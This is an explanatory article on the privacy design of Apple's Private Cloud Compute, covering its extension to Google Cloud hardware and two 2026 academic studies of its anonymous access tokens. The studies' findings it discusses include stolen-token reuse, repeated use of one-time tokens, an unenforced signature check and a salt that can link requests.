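Apple said in June 2026 that it had used the technology behind Google's Gemini models to build its next generation of models, which range from small ones on the device to large ones in the cloud. It also said it was extending PCC to Google Cloud for the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and using tools. Until then, InfoQ (2026) reported, every PCC request had run on Apple's own chips in data centres that Apple controlled. Apple's chips still handle other PCC requests. Apple's June statement does not mention the January agreement, so it doesn't establish whether that agreement already covered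 the move to Google's hardware.

The new version relies on Google's Titan security chip as well as the Intel and NVIDIA processors. Users now have to trust parts from more companies, but the arrangement partly answers Hearn. Apple says attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for components an attacker could use to extract user data. If this works as Apple describes, one vendor's false certificate would no longer be enough to impersonate such a component. Apple also keeps an append-only, cryptographically verifiable ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware that PCC uses, to guard against tampering in the supply chain.

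Apple still decides which software its devices will trust. The independent roots exist only in the Google Cloud version, so they add no protection to requests that run on Apple's own chips. Ernst & Young's latest report doesn't cover the Google hardware because its period ended before Apple announced the expansion. In a June 2026 talk, covered in Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), Apple's security chief Ivan Krstić said the company had refused to lower its security requirements for the move. In its own statement, Apple said the Google Cloud version would reach its full protections gradually, over a preview period that summer.

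## What tests against the working service found

Outsiders can send requests to a production PCC node from a Mac and see which ones it answers, but they can't look inside the node. Two university teams published such tests in 2026. Zhou and colleagues, at Ohio State University, released their paper in April. Dittmar and colleagues, at the Hasso Plattner Institute and TU Darmstadt, presented theirs at a security conference in June. Both teams studied the tokens used to admit requests to PCC, and both found mismatches among Apple's documentation, the published source and the live service.

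### Two tokens for one request

Apple doesn't charge for PCC, so it needs some way to limit who uses it and how much. Most services do this with accounts, but with accounts Apple would know who sent each prompt. PCC instead uses a variant of Privacy Pass, an internet standard that separates proving you may use a service from using it.

The device first contacts Apple's Identity Service and proves that it is eligible. This service knows which device it is dealing with, which is why it uses a blind signature. In simplified form, the service has a public key $(N, e)$ and a secret number $d$. The device picks a random number $r$ and disguises its token $m$ as

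$$m' = m\,r^e \bmod N.$$

The service signs $m'$ by raising it to the power $d$, which gives $m^d r \bmod N$. The device divides by $r$ to get $m^d$, a valid signature on $m$. The signed result is the TGT. The service can't recognise $m$ later because it received only $m'$, which could correspond to any token.

Next, the device sends the TGT through the outside relay to the Token Granting Service and gets back a batch of OTTs, again with blind signatures. Zhou and colleagues found that a Mac tries to keep about 50 on hand. They suspect Apple added this second stage because a TGT stays the same across requests and so could serve as an identifier. The Token Granting Service also enforces the usage limits by refusing to issue more OTTs for a TGT that has had too many.

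For each request, the device encrypts the TGT together with the prompt so that only the node can read them, and attaches an OTT outside the encryption for the PCC Gateway to check.

| Party | User's internet address | TGT | OTT | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity Service | Yes | Only in disguise | No | No |
| Relay | Yes | No | No | No |
| Token Granting Service | No | Yes | Only in disguise | No |
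| PCC Gateway | No | No | Yes | No |
| PCC node | No | Yes | Probably | Yes |

The "probably" is there because both teams inferred that the gateway forwards the OTT to the node.

Both kinds of token have the same five fields: a type, a nonce (a number that should be unique to the token), a challenge that identifies the issuer, the ID of the signing key, and the signature. Neither has an expiry date. A token stops working when the Apple key that signed it expires. In the Ohio State tests, this took about 12 hours for OTTs and at least several days for TGTs.

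### The check that doesn't reject anything by default

Zhou and colleagues read the part of CloudBoard, the request-handling code on the node, that deals with the TGT. For every request, the code collects the signing keys that are currently valid, looks for one whose ID matches the TGT's, and uses it to verify the signature. What happens after a failure depends on a setting called enforceTGTValidation. If $V$ means that the TGT is valid and $E$ means that the setting is on, the node goes ahead when

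$$V \lor \lnot E.$$

Because the setting is off by default, the condition always holds. The code does the check, suppresses the error and processes the request anyway.

By their account, Apple's documentation said that this validation was not yet implemented and might be used later against abuse. The discrepancy is fairly harmless, because a bad TGT gets through either way and the sender still needs a valid OTT to pass the gateway. But it shows how carefully someone has to read the source. A reader who found only the validation function would conclude that nodes reject bad TGTs. To learn that bad TGTs get through, they would also have to find the code that handles the error and the default value of the setting.

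### Stolen tokens on another Mac

Nothing in a TGT or an OTT ties it to the machine Apple issued it to. Zhou and colleagues tested the consequences on macOS 26.0. They used one Mac so heavily that Apple's services blocked it, then gave it tokens from a second Mac. The first Mac regained access immediately and could also obtain new OTTs.

Requests made with the stolen tokens counted against the second Mac's allowance. Once the team had used up the allowance, the second Mac reported that Apple Intelligence was unavailable, which its owner would probably take for an outage. Even an owner who suspected theft could not cancel the tokens.

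To steal the tokens, a thief needs to get malicious software onto the victim's Mac. In the version the team tested, the victim also has to approve a system dialog. The thief can then get free use of PCC and deny it to the victim, but the tokens don't reveal the victim's prompts or the answers. This is a security flaw, but it doesn't break Apple's promise that it can't read or keep user data.

PCC's anonymity makes the theft harder to detect. Apple doesn't see the sender's internet address, so it can't notice that a token has moved to a different machine. Zhou and colleagues argue that Apple should cryptographically bind tokens to their rightful user. Doing so without creating a new identifier is difficult. If every request carried proof from the same device key, for example, the gateway could be used to link the requests to that device.

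Apple confirmed the flaw, paid a bounty and assigned it the number CVE-2025-43509. *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.2* (2025), which Apple published with the update of 12 December, credits the four researchers. It lists the flaw under "Networking" and says only that an app might have been able to access sensitive user data and that Apple fixed this with "improved data protection". The entry does not indicate that the flaw concerned Apple Intelligence.

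INCIBE's *CVE-2025-43509* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity as medium, at 5.5 out of 10. It also lists fixes for the older macOS Sequoia and macOS Sonoma. Apple Intelligence doesn't run on Sonoma, so the fix may also protect other credentials that the same networking software handles.

In macOS 26.2, Apple moved the tokens to a part of the keychain that only programs with a special permission from Apple can read. Zhou and colleagues call this a mitigation rather than a solid fix, because an attacker with deeper control of the Mac could still get the tokens. The change is also entirely on the user's device, so it doesn't help Apple's servers recognise a stolen token. The team reported the remaining weakness, and in April said that Apple was working on further patches. They also suggest replacing the TGT signing keys every few hours, which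 would give a thief less time, and having the Secure Enclave encrypt the stored tokens.

### Five experiments with altered tokens

Dittmar and colleagues changed the tokens stored on their own Mac, then used Apple Intelligence as usual to see whether PCC still answered.

| Test | What the documentation, source or design implies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swap in another Mac's TGT, its OTTs, or both | The node verifies that the OTT came from the TGT, so mixed pairs should fail | All three swaps worked |
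| Use expired OTTs, with the expiry time stored on the Mac changed | Refusal | Refused |
| Use one OTT repeatedly | It works once | It worked 2 to 5 times, then stopped |
| Replace the whole TGT with zeros but keep valid OTTs | Acceptance, if enforceTGTValidation is at its default | Refused |
| Replace individual TGT fields with zeros | The source has a signature check, so a bad signature should fail if the check is enforced | Altered type, nonce and signature passed, even all together; an altered challenge or key ID failed |

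Only the mixed pairs clearly contradict Apple's documentation, though the team treats all three swaps as doing so. When the team swapped both tokens, the OTTs presumably came from the accompanying TGT. A service that can't identify a token's owner should accept them, which is also why the Ohio State team's stolen tokens worked.

PCC refused the expired OTTs, which shows that it enforces the time limit itself and doesn't rely on the Mac to discard old tokens. The Mac handled the refusal badly, reporting that the service was unavailable instead of fetching new tokens, though this situation would probably not arise in normal use.

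The reuse result is more surprising, because OTT stands for "one-time token." The team restarted the Mac and invalidated the TGT to rule out an open connection or a new OTT fetched in the background, but the old OTT still worked a few more times. To enforce single use, the gateway has to keep a record of every used token until it expires. If Apple runs several gateways and the records take time to reach all of them, a token might work a few times before every gateway rejects it. This is only a guess, because the experiment couldn't show the cause.

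Reusing an OTT would let the gateway link two requests to the same sender, but a Mac reuses OTTs only if its user tampers with it. Reuse therefore mainly weakens Apple's control over usage, which has other gaps too. Dittmar and colleagues could get OTTs for about 1,000 requests a day with one TGT, but they could also fetch six TGTs in a row for the same user and device before Apple stopped them.

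They also ran into a longer block, which disabled a TGT for one to two months, once after only 400 consecutive requests in a day. If the same TGT worked again afterwards, TGTs can last much longer than the several days the Ohio State team observed, and a stolen one would be useful for longer.

### How the salt can link requests

In standard Privacy Pass, a token's nonce is just a random number. Dittmar and colleagues found in the published source that PCC's OTTs work differently. Each OTT comes with a salt, an extra value stored alongside it, and its nonce must satisfy

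$$n_i = \text{SHA256}(T \,\|\, s_i),$$

where $T$ is the TGT, $s_i$ is the salt of the $i$-th OTT and $\|$ means joining the two end to end. SHA256 is a standard hash function. It always gives the same output for the same input, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the output.

The salt makes a device's requests harder to link. Without it, every OTT from the same TGT would have the nonce $\text{SHA256}(T)$, and the gateway could easily group the device's requests. With a different salt each time, the nonces $n_1$ and $n_2$ look unrelated. But someone who has $T$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ can calculate both hashes and compare them with the nonces in the two OTTs. If both match, the requests came from the same user on the same device, since the wrong TGT would almost certainly fail this test.

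According to the source, the salt lets PCC check whether an OTT came from a particular TGT. This would help if Apple started blocking abusive TGTs, because a blocked user couldn't attach somebody else's TGT to their own OTTs. However, when tested, the live service accepted OTTs paired with TGTs they hadn't come from, so the link between the two reduced privacy without providing the intended protection.

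How much work this takes depends on who holds the three parts. The gateway has $n_i$, but neither $T$ nor $s_i$. The Token Granting Service has $T$, but it received the OTT only in blinded form. Even if those two services pooled their records, they would still have to guess the salt, which is infeasible if the salt is long and random. Dittmar and colleagues say that Apple gives all three parts only to the node that processes the request.

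The same TGT arrives with each request, so if that node kept a list of TGTs, it could recognise a returning device by comparing them, without using the formula. The formula adds a way to match a decrypted request to the gateway's record of an OTT.

Suppose one request contains an email about a medical appointment, and another a letter signed with the sender's full name. The tokens don't identify the user, but anyone who linked the two requests could learn whose appointment it was. Apple reduces this risk by spreading requests across nodes, so any one node should receive few from the same device. The node is also supposed to discard everything after it answers, which would remove the link. A node that kept data could also keep the prompts, which would be a bigger problem for the user than the salt.

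In their conference slides, Dittmar and colleagues summarise Apple's promise as being that nobody can link a request to the user or to other requests. Such a link between two anonymous requests would break that promise. It would not necessarily break the narrower one Apple made in June 2024, when it said that an attacker should not be able to go after the data of specific, targeted users.

The team reported its findings to Apple before publication. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation, but left the protocol and the checks unchanged. That seems defensible for the salt, as long as nodes discard the tokens. The unenforced signature check will matter more if Apple starts blocking TGTs for abuse, because an abuser might avoid the block by altering the nonce.

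### Where the two studies clash

Zhou and colleagues write that an OTT cannot be reused once the gateway has accepted it. They don't describe trying to reuse one, so this is probably their account of how the protocol should work. Dittmar and colleagues did try, so their result is better evidence.

Their disagreement over the TGT is harder to resolve. If the live nodes use the default setting, they should accept any TGT, which would explain why one with a bad signature passed. It could also explain the mixed pairs, if the same setting covers the check that an OTT came from its TGT. That check also can't have been in force when the altered TGTs passed, because changing any part of $T$ changes $\text{SHA256}(T \,\|\, s_i)$, so the OTT's nonce would no longer match.

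But neither value of enforceTGTValidation explains all the results. The default, off, can't explain why the service refused an all-zero TGT and one with an altered challenge or key ID. If the setting were on, the service should also have refused the TGT with the bad signature.

The production nodes may have been running different code, with a separate check on those two fields. Or the Mac may not have sent the altered tokens at all. Apple Intelligence stopped working on the Mac, and Dittmar and colleagues concluded from this that the node had rejected the all-zero TGT, but a check in the Mac's own software could have had the same effect. For example, the Mac might use the challenge and key ID to look up a stored token and find no match.

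Capturing the network traffic would show whether the request left the Mac. The Ohio State team captured traffic in its own experiments to confirm that the stolen tokens were the ones in use. Neither paper reports which PCC release answered. If that were known, a researcher could try the same altered tokens on that release in the VRE, with the setting on and off.

### What a Mac can't observe

These experiments all test which requests PCC accepts. They can't show what a node keeps, just as the outputs of Husain and Nguyen's two photo programs didn't show which one was storing data. Dittmar and colleagues did find some indirect evidence: when their tool sent each question without any earlier conversation, the answers showed no influence from previous requests. This suggests that PCC wasn't feeding old prompts back into the model, but a node could still store prompts without using them in its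 answers.

Neither study reports that Apple stored or exposed the content of any request, but their methods would miss many faults inside a node, such as the darwin-init flaw that Apple fixed in 2026. Cyber Security News says that flaw could have let an attacker redirect sensitive data about AI requests to an outside server.
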